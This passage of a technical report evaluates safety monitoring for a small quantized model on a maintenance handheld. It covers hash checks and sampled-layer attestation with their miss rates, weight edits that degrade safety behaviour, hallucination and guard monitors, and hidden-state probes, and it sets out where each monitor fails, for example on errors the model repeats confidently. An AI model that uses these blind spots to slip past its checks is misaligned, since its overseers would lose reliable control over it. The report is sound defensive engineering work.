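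Deng and colleagues set no threshold for K and say each mission should derive one from its own validation. They tested only on general text and reasoning questions, not on flight hardware or space tasks.

### Faults in the stored weights

A build can also change after testing. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) explains that radiation, voltage noise and ageing can flip bits in the hardware that stores or processes a model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 simulated trials of random bit flips in an 8-bit model with 125 million weights. Most left the model's predictions close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) degraded them severely.

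Severe damage is easy to notice, but a model that has lost some of its safety behaviour and still writes fluently is harder to detect. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) reports that changing 0.19% of the weights in one 7-billion-weight model could seriously degrade its safety behaviour, while general accuracy fell only from 52.2% to 51.6%. The changes were made deliberately in software and affected millions of weights, so the result does not show that a few accidental bit flips would have the same effect.

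Compression also affects how far a fault spreads. In the format Deng and colleagues used, 128 weights share one scale factor, so a single corrupted scale factor alters all 128. They suggest scale factors may need stronger protection than individual weights.

### What integrity checks and attestation detect

The simplest protection is to compare the file's cryptographic hash with the one the maker recorded at release. This detects damaged storage, an incomplete update or the wrong build. The check has to cover the runtime, prompt and monitor as well as the weights, since all of them affect the answer.

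A matching hash shows that the file was identical to the released version when it was checked. It does not detect bits that flip in working memory after the model has loaded, or errors in calculation. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that calculation errors can alter a result without any visible warning. The hash will also match if the maker released a build that omits the capacitor warning.

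Attestation, in which a protected part of the device verifies what the rest of the device is executing, can check the model while it is running. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let hardware vendors prevent unauthorised models from running on their devices. Before release, the vendor adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer produces a secret pattern of bits for certain inputs. After every 100 tokens, a program in isolated memory on the device checks the patterns of a few randomly chosen layers and stops the model if any bit is wrong.

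Because each check samples only a few layers, it can miss a change. With L layers, of which t have changed and the program samples k, the chance of missing all the changed ones is:

P(miss) = C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two layers of a 3-billion-weight model with 28 layers have been changed and each check samples two layers, the chance that a check misses both changed layers is 325/378, or 86%. The chance that ten checks all miss them is 22%. On the handheld, ten checks would take 1,000 tokens, or about 33 answers of 30 tokens, so a technician could receive many answers from an altered model before the device stopped it.

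The formula also assumes that a changed layer always fails when the program samples it. But a layer passes if all its pattern bits still match, so the check could miss a small accidental fault that a hash would detect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs other defences if an attacker replaces only part of a layer or attaches extra weights to the model.

The checks also take time, increasing the average time per token by 19.6% for 4-bit models on an ordinary Arm-based device. Over 100 tokens, that adds about one second on a handheld that writes 20 tokens per second. If generation pauses during each check, about one answer in three would take an extra second, which is more than the handheld's reserve of 0.3 seconds.

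Adding the secret pattern also creates a new build. Zhang and colleagues found almost no effect on general accuracy, but Kaya's results show that a small change to the weights can still alter refusals. The maker should therefore add the pattern before running the safety tests.

A less demanding addition would be a short test each time the device starts, in which the handheld answers a few fixed questions and compares the text with stored answers. Such a comparison appears feasible, since two models reproduced every reply exactly when Kaya repeated 100 prompts on unchanged weights, always choosing the most probable token. The test would catch some faults in memory or calculation that a file hash misses, but it would miss any that affect only questions outside the test.

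### Testing the shipped build

These experiments support the view that the maker should test the exact file that will ship, with the device's runtime, prompt and settings. The test should include the monitor, because a threshold chosen on the 16-bit model may not suit the 4-bit one. The maker has to repeat the comparison after changing the compression method, the sample text it uses or the runtime, even if the number of bits stays the same.

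Refusal benchmarks cannot be the main evidence for the handheld, because its hazards are wrong steps, missing warnings, late answers and refusals of legitimate questions. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a set of harmful requests, but it would not help the technician whose colleague has had a shock. Kaya's 4-bit Llama build complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled them.

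The maker therefore needs questions from the maintenance manual, including urgent ones about electric shocks, and somebody qualified to mark the answers. At five seconds per answer, the handheld could answer 1,000 questions in less than an hour and a half. Marking the answers would take much longer, because the marker has to look for missing warnings as well as wrong steps. None of the three comparison studies counted missing warnings, so the maker cannot use them to judge whether 4-bit weights make such omissions more common.

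## Benchmarks of monitors that read only text or token probabilities

Testing the shipped build can show how often it omits a warning, but it can't predict which answers will omit one. To catch those answers, the handheld needs a monitor that scores each reply while the technician waits. If the runtime returns only text, the maker can use rules, small classifiers or comparisons between repeated answers. Some runtimes also return token probabilities, which allow scores that take less compute.

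### How the monitors work

The simplest monitor is a set of rules. The maker lists the warnings that belong to each procedure in the manual. When the technician asks about a panel, a program finds the procedure, searches the answer for each warning and raises an alarm if one is missing. The check takes almost no time, but its result depends on the answer's wording. A rule that searches for "five minutes" would flag an answer that says "300 seconds" and pass one that says "there is no need to wait five minutes".

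A small classifier is a separate model trained on labelled examples to score text. An input classifier reads the question before the language model starts, so it can stop a harmful request but cannot catch a wrong answer. An output classifier reads the answer, sometimes with a passage that should support it. Many output classifiers perform natural language inference (NLI), which means estimating whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

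Other monitors make the language model answer the same question several times, choosing tokens at random. The assumption is that a model will repeat what it has learned but vary its guesses. Counting shared words takes the least compute of the ways to compare the answers. ROUGE-L, a common score, finds the longest sequence of words that two answers share in the same order, even if other words come between them. If the answers have m and n words and the shared sequence has s, the score is 2s / (m + n).

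Word overlap can rate a dangerous contradiction of an answer as more similar to it than a harmless rewording. "Wait five minutes before touching the capacitor" and "wait one minute before touching the capacitor" share five of their seven words in order, so they score 10/14, or 0.71. "Leave the capacitor for five minutes" agrees with the first but scores only 4/13, or 0.31, against it.

Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a version that needs only text:

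1. The language model generates several answers to the question.
2. An NLI model compares them, and the program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The program calculates the share p of the answers in each group.
4. It computes H = −Σ p ln p and raises an alarm if H is above a threshold.

Suppose three of five answers give the technician a wait of five minutes, one gives one minute and one gives ten. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), which is about 0.95 nats. H would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning, and ln 5, or about 1.61, if each had a different meaning. The standard version also uses the probability of each answer, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the text-only version worked about as well.

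The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT compares the answer the user will receive with each extra answer. The score is either the share of extra answers that contradict it or the average probability of a contradiction. If the handheld's answer is five minutes and two of the five extra answers give a different time, the share is 0.4.

Token-probability scores can be computed without generating extra answers. Perplexity, for example, is exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ), where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 give a perplexity of about 1.33, and complete certainty gives 1. A related score, the token margin, measures how much more probable each token was than the alternatives. Both scores average over tokens, so one doubtful word may barely change them. If 29 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the token for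 the number of minutes has 0.3, the perplexity is 1.09, compared with 1.05 if all 30 had 0.95.

### What five extra answers cost

At 20 tokens per second, the handheld takes 1.5 seconds to write a 30-token answer. Writing five more in sequence would add 7.5 seconds, but the spoken reply must begin within 4 seconds of the question.

Generating the answers in a batch is much faster because most of the decode time is spent fetching the weights, and a batch of six can use each fetch for all six answers. Ideally, the batch would take about 1.5 seconds, within the two seconds allowed for generation. But the processor also has to do six times the arithmetic. If that made each step 50% slower, the batch would take 2.25 seconds and exceed the limit.

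The comparisons also take time. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) timed several text-only monitors on an Apple M4 laptop, using only its main processor. ROUGE-L handled about 900 comparisons per second, while an NLI model with 184 million weights handled 3.9. The table applies those speeds to five extra answers.

| Monitor | Access level | Extra answers | Other work |
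|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Text only | None | A text search |
| Small classifier | Text only | None | One run of a small model |
| Word overlap | Text only | 5 | 5 comparisons, about 6 ms |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text only | 5 | 5 NLI comparisons, about 1.3 s |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, or token probabilities | 5 | Up to 20 NLI comparisons, about 5 s |
| Perplexity or token margin | Token probabilities | None | A short calculation per token |

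The NLI times are only a rough guide to the handheld's speed. Its answers are shorter than the texts Faujdar and Kadvani compared, which would make it faster, but its processor is probably slower than a new laptop's. Either way, the design allows 0.2 seconds for the monitor, so semantic entropy looks out of reach without a much faster NLI model. Perplexity fits easily within that limit. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised the time per token from 31.9 to 32.9 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

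### An audit of four monitors on small 4-bit models

The best-known results for semantic entropy come from larger models. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of tasks and models, using models with 7 to 70 billion weights and ten answers per question. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats every difference in wording as a difference in meaning.

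Mittal and Mittal asked whether such results hold for models that fit on a device. They ran 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B on a single cloud GPU and gave each model 200 questions from TriviaQA, with no reference text. A program marked the answers by matching them to reference answers. The monitors that compare answers used five extra answers per question. The table gives AUROC with 95% intervals.

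| Monitor | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Word overlap | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |

Semantic entropy ranked last on Llama and first on Qwen. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.80, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Mittal and Mittal conclude that a maker cannot rely on a ranking from another model. They also note that word overlap did about as well as the two methods that need an NLI model.

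The advice is sensible, but the evidence for a reversal is weak. Four monitors can be ranked in only 24 ways, and four of those would give a correlation of −0.80 or lower. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation that low would occur by chance one time in six.

The small number of correct answers is an even bigger problem. The program marked only 12 of Llama's 200 answers correct, and 5 of Qwen's. AUROC averages over the correct answers, so each of Qwen's five accounts for a fifth of the result. Moving one from the safest rank to the riskiest would change AUROC by 0.20, while the four Qwen values differ by less than 0.04. The intervals reflect some of this uncertainty, and they overlap for every pair of monitors on the same model.

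Even those few labels are doubtful. *Shed-Hd* (Vathul, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from the same family, on TriviaQA questions. It got 33% right when GPT-4o compared the meaning of its answers with the reference, while the larger model in the audit got 6% under strict matching. Prompts and settings differed, but strict matching may well have rejected correct answers written as full sentences. If so, the answers that passed would mostly be short, and short answers tend to share more of their words when the model repeats them, which could make the overlap monitor look more accurate than it is.

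That monitor also needs more computation than the paper's list of contributions suggests. It is described there as needing no random answers, but in the method section it compares the main answer with the same five extra answers. It doesn't need the NLI model, but it does need time to generate those answers. Token margin is the only one of the four monitors that needs neither the NLI model nor extra answers.

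### A larger comparison

Liu and colleagues tested the same Llama model on far more questions, with three extra answers per question. The questions covered everyday reasoning (CSQA, 1,221 questions) and mathematics (GSM8K, 1,319, and AQuA, 254). They also tested Qwen2.5 7B. One of their monitors, P(True), prompts the model to classify its own answer as true or false and uses the probability of "true" as the score. The table shows AUROC for CSQA, GSM8K and AQuA, in that order.

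| Monitor | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.63, 0.70, 0.73 | 0.62, 0.72, 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.48, 0.51, 0.39 | 0.68, 0.70, 0.73 |
| Word overlap | 0.63, 0.74, 0.71 | 0.61, 0.72, 0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.64, 0.74, 0.66 | 0.60, 0.76, 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61, 0.64, 0.65 | 0.59, 0.67, 0.70 |

Word overlap beat semantic entropy in all six comparisons, which is stronger evidence for the audit's point about methods that need little compute than the audit itself provides. Liu and colleagues think that comparing meanings works less well on reasoning problems because a model can reach the right answer in many ways. Perplexity also beat semantic entropy each time, and it doesn't require the model to generate extra answers.

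P(True) more clearly fails to carry over from one model to another. It was useful on the 7-billion-weight model but no better than chance on the smaller one. Size may be the reason, since Farquhar and colleagues also saw P(True) improve as models grew. A maker who read only the results for larger models could easily choose P(True) for the handheld.

None of these scores is high. Even at 0.70, the monitor puts three out of ten pairs in the wrong order.

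### When the labels are wrong

Mittal and Mittal also ran their four monitors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, and seven of the eight intervals included 0.5. They attribute the drop to the labels, which came from a program that compared the words of each answer with lists of true and false statements. The program rated 62% of Llama's answers and 59.5% of Qwen's as correct, while published results for models of this size are below 30%.

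A rough calculation shows how far such labeling errors can lower a monitor's measured AUROC. Suppose a model answers 60 of 200 questions correctly and the program also marks 60 wrong answers as correct, so half of the "correct" group is wrong. A perfect monitor would rank the 60 truly correct answers as safest, but it would not be expected to separate the other 60 from the remaining 80 wrong answers. Its measured AUROC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. By the same calculation, a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.70 would have a measured AUROC of 0.60.

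Faulty labels could therefore explain most of the drop, but perhaps not all. Liu and colleagues got values between 0.50 and 0.64 for four probability scores on the same questions with Llama 3.2 3B. Questions about misconceptions may be hard for monitors that measure uncertainty, because the wrong answer appears so often in the model's training data.

A qualified person should therefore check at least a sample of the labels before the handheld's maker compares monitors. Automatic marking is especially risky for maintenance answers, because swapping "before" for "after" can turn a correct step into a lethal one.

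### Checking an answer against a source

The handheld can look up the relevant paragraph in the manual, which was not possible in the trivia tests. Faujdar and Kadvani tested monitors for this situation that need only the answer and a source text, with no access to the language model. The test set, HaluEval, pairs sources with faithful answers and with plausible false ones that ChatGPT was prompted to write. The table gives AUROC on 2,000 examples per task. The combined monitor adds the NLI score to a similarity score from a model that turns sentences into vectors.

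| Monitor | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 |
| NLI | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| NLI and similarity combined | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 |

With 2,000 examples, the intervals are only about 0.02 either way. On question answering, the combined monitor at its chosen threshold missed about 23% of false answers and flagged about 17% of faithful ones. NLI alone missed 37.5% and flagged about 10%.

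Some of this success may come from how ChatGPT wrote the false answers. They share more words with the source than the faithful answers do, so the researchers counted high overlap and similarity as signs of an error. On the handheld, an answer that closely follows the manual should be safer. If a maker copied the combined monitor unchanged, it could flag the answers that follow the manual most closely. NLI does not have this problem, because it checks whether the source supports the answer.

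The results for summaries were near chance partly because the NLI model read only the first 800 characters of documents with a median length of about 3,500. Giving it 1,600 characters raised AUROC from 0.567 to 0.629, but giving it 3,200, more than it was designed for, lowered AUROC to 0.577. The researchers then split each document into pieces, compared every sentence of the summary with every piece, and averaged the best match for each sentence. This raised AUROC to 0.683 but needed about twenty times as many NLI runs. On the handheld, it would be better to find the right paragraph first and compare the answer with that.

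Even one comparison took about a quarter of a second on the laptop, slightly more than the handheld allows. A monitor that checks whether the manual supports the answer will pass an answer that gives a correct step but omits its warning, because the manual supports the step. The maker could also reverse the comparison and check whether the answer implies each warning in the paragraph, but this would need one NLI run per warning, and Faujdar and Kadvani did not test it.

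### Patterns in the token probabilities

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) trains a small network to read token probabilities in order instead of averaging them. At each token, the network receives the logarithms of 20 probabilities, for the chosen token and the leading alternatives, along with five calculated values, such as how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives. It reads this sequence forwards and backwards, averages its results over the 15% of tokens where it responds most strongly, and outputs the probability that the answer is wrong.

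HALT has about 5 million weights, so it should need less than 1% of the arithmetic per token that a 3-billion-weight model does. Shapiro and colleagues do not report its speed. HALT reads backwards as well as forwards, so it can only start once the answer is complete. A forward-only version, which could run while the model is writing, performed worse.

The researchers measured performance mainly by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong answers and one for acceptable answers. Each F1 score combines the share of that type of answer the monitor finds with the share of its verdicts for that type that are right. Random guessing scores about 0.51 on their data. HALT scored 0.67 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.63 with Llama 3.2 3B. Perplexity, computed from the 8B model's probabilities, scored 0.34. A text classifier trained on the same examples, with about 30 times as many weights as HALT,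 scored 0.62.

Most of these tests used answers from other models. The researchers fed each answer through the language model and recorded the probability it gave to every token. On the handheld, those probabilities would be for the model's own output. In a smaller test with the 8B model's own answers, HALT's AUROC depended heavily on the task. The figures for the other monitors come from an earlier paper.

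| Monitor | CoQA (conversational questions) | SQuAD (questions about a passage) | XSUM (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

SQuAD is closest to a technician asking about a paragraph in the manual, which is encouraging for the handheld. But HALT has to be trained on the particular model it will monitor. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the version trained on Llama to Qwen's probabilities, macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to guessing. Training takes only 10 to 25 minutes on a data-centre GPU, so most of the work is in collecting labelled answers. Compression also changes the probabilities, so the maker should train HALT on the 4-bit build's output.

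ShED-HD, by Vathul and colleagues, is smaller still, with about 650,000 weights. It calculates the entropy of the 100 most probable choices for each of the first 64 tokens, and a network then detects patterns in the series of entropies. It therefore needs more probabilities per token than HALT, and some interfaces return only 20.

The ShED-HD paper tests its method on Llama 3.2 1B with biomedical, trivia and quiz-show questions. When the test questions came from a different set than the training questions, ShED-HD scored a macro-F1 of 0.65 on the biomedical questions, 0.67 on trivia and 0.68 on the quiz-show questions. Semantic entropy with ten answers scored 0.61, 0.73 and 0.68. ShED-HD thus came close to a method that has to generate ten times as much text, at least on short answers from one small model. The paper reports no timings from an edge device, although its title refers to detection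 on such devices.

### Guard classifiers

Guard classifiers check text for harmful content rather than factual errors, and the best-known ones are themselves language models. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current guard models have 1 to 9 billion weights and take seconds per check on an ordinary processor. The largest would need more memory than the handheld's main model.

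*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports figures for a much smaller guard, with fewer than 5 million parameters, that feeds word counts to a set of decision trees. On a Xeon server processor, it took 39 milliseconds per prompt in its fast configuration and 85 in another. It flagged 5.9% of legitimate prompts on sensitive subjects. On the handheld, those could include the question about cutting the supply after a colleague has had a shock, and blocking it would create the refusal hazard.

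*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) proposes using guards in stages. Simple text rules go first, a small classifier handles the cases they leave undecided, and a larger model on a GPU handles the rest. A device without a GPU could use the first two stages and send undecided cases to its fallback. LiteLMGuard, which *SAFESHIELD* cites, fits the handheld more closely because it is designed to run on the device and protect small models weakened by quantization.

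These guards would catch few wrong maintenance steps. "Remove the cover, then test for voltage" contains nothing that a general guard would recognise as harmful. To catch such steps, a guard needs examples of dangerous maintenance advice.

### SafeLLM and offshore wind maintenance

*Safety Monitoring for Large Language Models* (Walker, Rothon and colleagues, 2024) describes SafeLLM, an early monitor, developed at the University of Hull, for a language model that recommends repairs to offshore wind turbines. Operators can face 500 alarms in a day, and the researchers worried that pressure to restart turbines would make crews less careful.

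SafeLLM turns each recommendation into a vector of 512 numbers and compares it with the vectors of known unsafe sentences. If the recommendation is too close to one of them, the system discards it and generates another. The monitor reads only the text, and it adds one run of a small sentence model plus the comparisons.

Real maintenance data was scarce, so the researchers had ChatGPT write 2,400 sentences and label each one safe or unsafe. They used 400 of the unsafe sentences as the dictionary and tested on the other 1,600 and on 400 safe ones. With the threshold set to balance the two kinds of error, their proposed new use of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of numbers has to move to match another, classified about 62% of sentences correctly. Cosine similarity, the standard measure of the angle between two vectors, classified about 78% correctly, missing roughly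 22% of the unsafe sentences and flagging about the same share of the safe ones. The researchers tried different thresholds on the test sentences themselves, so performance on new sentences would probably be lower.

The method struggles because sentences with opposite meanings can score as similar. In the paper's example, "Follow safe practices" and "Ignore safe practices" had a cosine similarity of 0.81. An instruction to test for voltage after removing a cover would probably score just as close to the correct instruction.

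Walker and colleagues also describe a second layer that compares an answer with other randomly generated ones, much as SelfCheckGPT does, but they give no results for it. They called their findings preliminary and planned to have experts in the field validate the sentences. The later benchmarks by Faujdar and Kadvani, by Mittal and Mittal, and by Liu and colleagues have better controls and compare more methods. However, they all use general questions, so the ChatGPT-written test of SafeLLM is still the only one here about maintenance.

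### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

Suppose the handheld's model has learned from other equipment that one minute is long enough for a capacitor to discharge. It gives that answer five times out of five, with a high probability for every token. Semantic entropy is 0, SelfCheckGPT finds no contradiction, word overlap is high and perplexity is close to 1, so the answer would pass all four checks. The same happens if the model omits the warning every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not help with such systematic errors.

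Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all meant the same as the model's wrong main answer. They tested monitors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors where the sampled answers varied, using four models with 7 to 14 billion weights and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROC.

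| Monitor | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition here, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the answers agree. Values below 0.5 are possible because correct answers sometimes vary, which makes them look riskier than the repeated errors. The result for token probability is more informative, because the definition of a repeated error does not require the model to give it a high probability.

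A better model would not necessarily solve the problem of self-consistent errors, which these monitors miss. Across models from 1 to 72 billion weights, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors as a model improves.

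Different models tend to make different errors, though. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. If both fit into the handheld's memory, a second model might disagree with the one-minute answer, but two small models could share more mistakes than these much larger ones. Comparing the answer with the manual does not depend on the model's confidence. If the paragraph gives five minutes, a rule that looks for that number will flag "one minute".

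## Experiments with monitors that read hidden states

A rule that compares answers with the manual will catch the one-minute capacitor error only if it can parse the manual's wording of the waiting time. Hidden states, the numbers inside a model's layers, offer another way to find such errors. They may differ between correct and wrong answers even when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and a small program may be able to be trained to detect the difference.

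### How a linear probe works

The simplest program of this kind is a linear probe. The handheld's maker would build one as follows:

1. A qualified person marks a set of the model's answers as hazardous or acceptable.
2. The model processes each answer, and a program saves the hidden state h from one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all the tokens.
3. A standard fitting method, logistic regression, chooses a list of weights w and a number b. It tries to bring σ(w·h + b) close to 1 for hazardous answers and close to 0 for acceptable ones, where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).
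4. The maker sets the alarm threshold using other labelled answers.

Suppose h had only three entries, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 and b = −1. Then w·h + b = 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 1 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. The monitor would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

The hidden state has 2,048 entries, so the probe needs 2,048 multiplications per token. The model needs about 3 billion, so the probe adds less than a millionth to the arithmetic. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's layers contain, and later used them as safety monitors.

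A probe doesn't need logits, so it also works with a runtime that returns hidden states but not logits. With text-only interfaces, such as Apple's and Google's from 2025, the maker cannot use a probe on the model itself.

### Predicting wrong answers in mathematics

Most probe experiments concern harmful conversation, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also tested whether probes could predict wrong answers to mathematical problems. The experiment used four models with 4 to 12 billion weights and trained each probe on 2,000 labelled solutions. The probe read the average of the hidden states over the first 128 tokens, usually before the model had finished its solution.

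The average AUROC was 0.78. With the threshold set to let through 10% of the wrong solutions, the probes rejected 59% of the correct ones. On a different set of mathematical problems, AUROC fell to 0.63, and the probes rejected 82% of the correct solutions when letting through 10% of the wrong ones. If the handheld's probe did no better, technicians would hear the manual's paragraph in place of most acceptable answers.

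### AERIC: three scores from one run

The monitor in *AERIC* is more elaborate and looks for harmful dialogue. At each token it reads the current hidden state, a summary of the prompt's hidden states and its own previous score, all of which already exist by then. Fixed matrices first reduce each hidden state to 128 numbers, and three small linear functions, called heads, then produce one score each:

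- The hazard head estimates whether harmful text will begin within the next 16 tokens. Its training data mark the point at which each harmful answer becomes harmful.
- The support head looks for signs of safe, supportive or calming advice, which count against an alarm.
- The residual head scores how the hidden state differs from the prompt summary. The researchers trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, so that the unsafe answer would score higher.

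If f, c and r are the three scores, the combined score for a token is g = f − αc + βr, where α and β are fixed weights. The monitor then smooths this score:

mₜ = 0.3gₜ + 0.7mₜ₋₁

The monitor raises an alarm when m reaches a threshold, which was about 1.39 for Qwen3 8B. If m starts at 0 and g jumps to 2 and stays there, m rises to 0.6, 1.02, 1.31 and then 1.52, so the alarm comes at the fourth token. A single score of 2 followed by zeros would never trigger the alarm.

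The heads have 387 trainable numbers in total. Including the fixed matrices, the complete monitor for Qwen3 8B stores about 1.6 million numbers, or a little over 6 MB. This is still very small compared with the handheld's 1.5 GB model.

The researchers trained the hazard head on 1,024 examples of explicitly harmful text, then tested the whole monitor on less obvious harm, using 1,094 examples from the conversation dataset DiaSafety and 550 from Harmful Advice. They compared the monitor with separate guard models. The table gives AUROC with 95% intervals.

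| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC on Qwen3 8B | 0.714 (0.684–0.743) | 0.858 (0.822–0.893) |
| AERIC on Gemma 4 E4B | 0.718 (0.688–0.747) | 0.829 (0.786–0.869) |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 (0.651–0.713) | 0.822 (0.783–0.858) |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.686 (0.659–0.712) | 0.678 (0.657–0.701) |

AERIC's lead over Qwen3Guard is small and the intervals overlap. But it needs no second model with 4 billion weights.

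The support head helped most on Harmful Advice, where adding it to the hazard head raised AUROC on Qwen3 8B from 0.687 to 0.843. A monitor that has learned only to recognize harm apparently scores firm but safe advice as hazardous. The same could easily happen with maintenance answers, because a good warning about a charged capacitor also mentions death and electric shock.

### How early the alarm comes

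The AUROC figures use the score at the end of each answer, so they do not measure early warning. To test early warning, the researchers gave the models 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and instructed them not to refuse. AERIC raised an alarm within 8 tokens for 57.5% of Qwen3 8B's answers and within 64 tokens for 64.4%. Stopping at the alarm would have withheld an average of 33 tokens per answer. With Gemma, the alarm rates were 34.4% and 46.6%.

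Most of the alarms came almost immediately, which suggests that the monitor was often responding to the request rather than to a change partway through the answer. An input check might have caught many of the same cases. All the requests were harmful, so the test could not measure how often AERIC would interrupt acceptable answers. The researchers had limited false alarms to 10%, but on a different dataset. The guard models ran at their standard thresholds, so their much lower alarm rates are hard to compare with AERIC's.

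If the alarm came at the eighth token, the handheld could start reading the manual's paragraph after 0.4 seconds of generation, about a second sooner than if it waited for a full 30-token answer.

AERIC increased the average response time by 2.34% on a workstation graphics card, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard. AERIC's increase was about 27 milliseconds for an answer of up to 64 tokens. If the same percentage applied to the handheld, two seconds of generation would take about 47 milliseconds longer, well within the 200 milliseconds set aside for the monitor.

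### Extra computation for doubtful cases

A linear probe weighs each entry of the hidden state separately, so it can miss a pattern that depends on two entries together. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add terms that multiply entries with each other. They call the result a truncated polynomial classifier, because the monitor can stop after any term. If z is the average hidden state over the prompt, the score after n terms is:

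s = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, for k = 2 to n

The quadratic term (k = 2) covers pairs of entries, and the cubic term covers groups of three. The researchers used terms up to k = 5. Storing a separate weight for every pair of 2,048 entries would take about 4 million numbers, and a weight for every group of three would take about 8.6 billion. Each higher term therefore uses only 64 weighted sums uₖᵣ·z, raises each to the power k, multiplies it by a weight λₖᵣ and adds the results. Training starts with the linear probe and adds one term at a time, leaving the earlier terms unchanged.

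In use, the monitor first calculates the linear score and converts it to a probability. If the maker treats probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain, the monitor immediately passes a prompt with a probability of 0.03 or raises an alarm for one with 0.97. For a prompt with 0.6, it also calculates the quadratic term, and it continues with further terms until the probability leaves the uncertain range or it has used every term.

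Oldfield and colleagues trained these monitors on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to disguise a harmful request. The table shows F1 on the test prompts, in percent, for the layer that did best on validation prompts.

| Model | Linear probe | All five terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 88.1 |
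| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.5 |

The extra terms raised F1 by at most 1.4 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the model closest to the handheld's, choosing another layer raised it just as much. A linear probe on layer 12 scored 84.6% on the test prompts, slightly more than all five terms on layer 16. The gains from the extra terms were larger for some types of harm, reaching almost 10 points of accuracy for Gemma 3 27B on requests for a person's private information. With Gemma, stopping early often gave about the same F1 as using every term and required little more computation on average than the linear probe.

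Validation results were far too optimistic. On prompts randomly held out from the training set, the linear probe for Llama 3.2 3B scored 95.1%, almost 12 points higher than on the separate test set. On ToxicChat, a dataset with a different definition of harm, the linear probe for Gemma 3 27B missed 21% of the toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the permitted ones. On a set of moderation examples from OpenAI, the same probe flagged 33% of the permitted texts. The handheld's maker should therefore test a probe on questions from technicians who had no part in writing the training set.

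### Variable computation and a fixed deadline

Stopping early reduces the average computation, but the time limit has to cover the longest path. The slow cases are also the doubtful answers, which are probably the ones that most need checking. If the maker set the limit for an average case, the monitor would run out of time on those answers.

The conflict hardly matters with these polynomials. For 2,048 entries and 64 sums per term, all five terms need about 527,000 multiplications, less than 0.02% of what the model needs for one token. The handheld could calculate every term every time and take about the same time for each prompt. The conflict becomes serious if doubtful cases go to a guard model that takes seconds, because the maker would then have to reserve those seconds for every answer or use the fallback for all doubtful cases.

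### Which updates make a monitor stale

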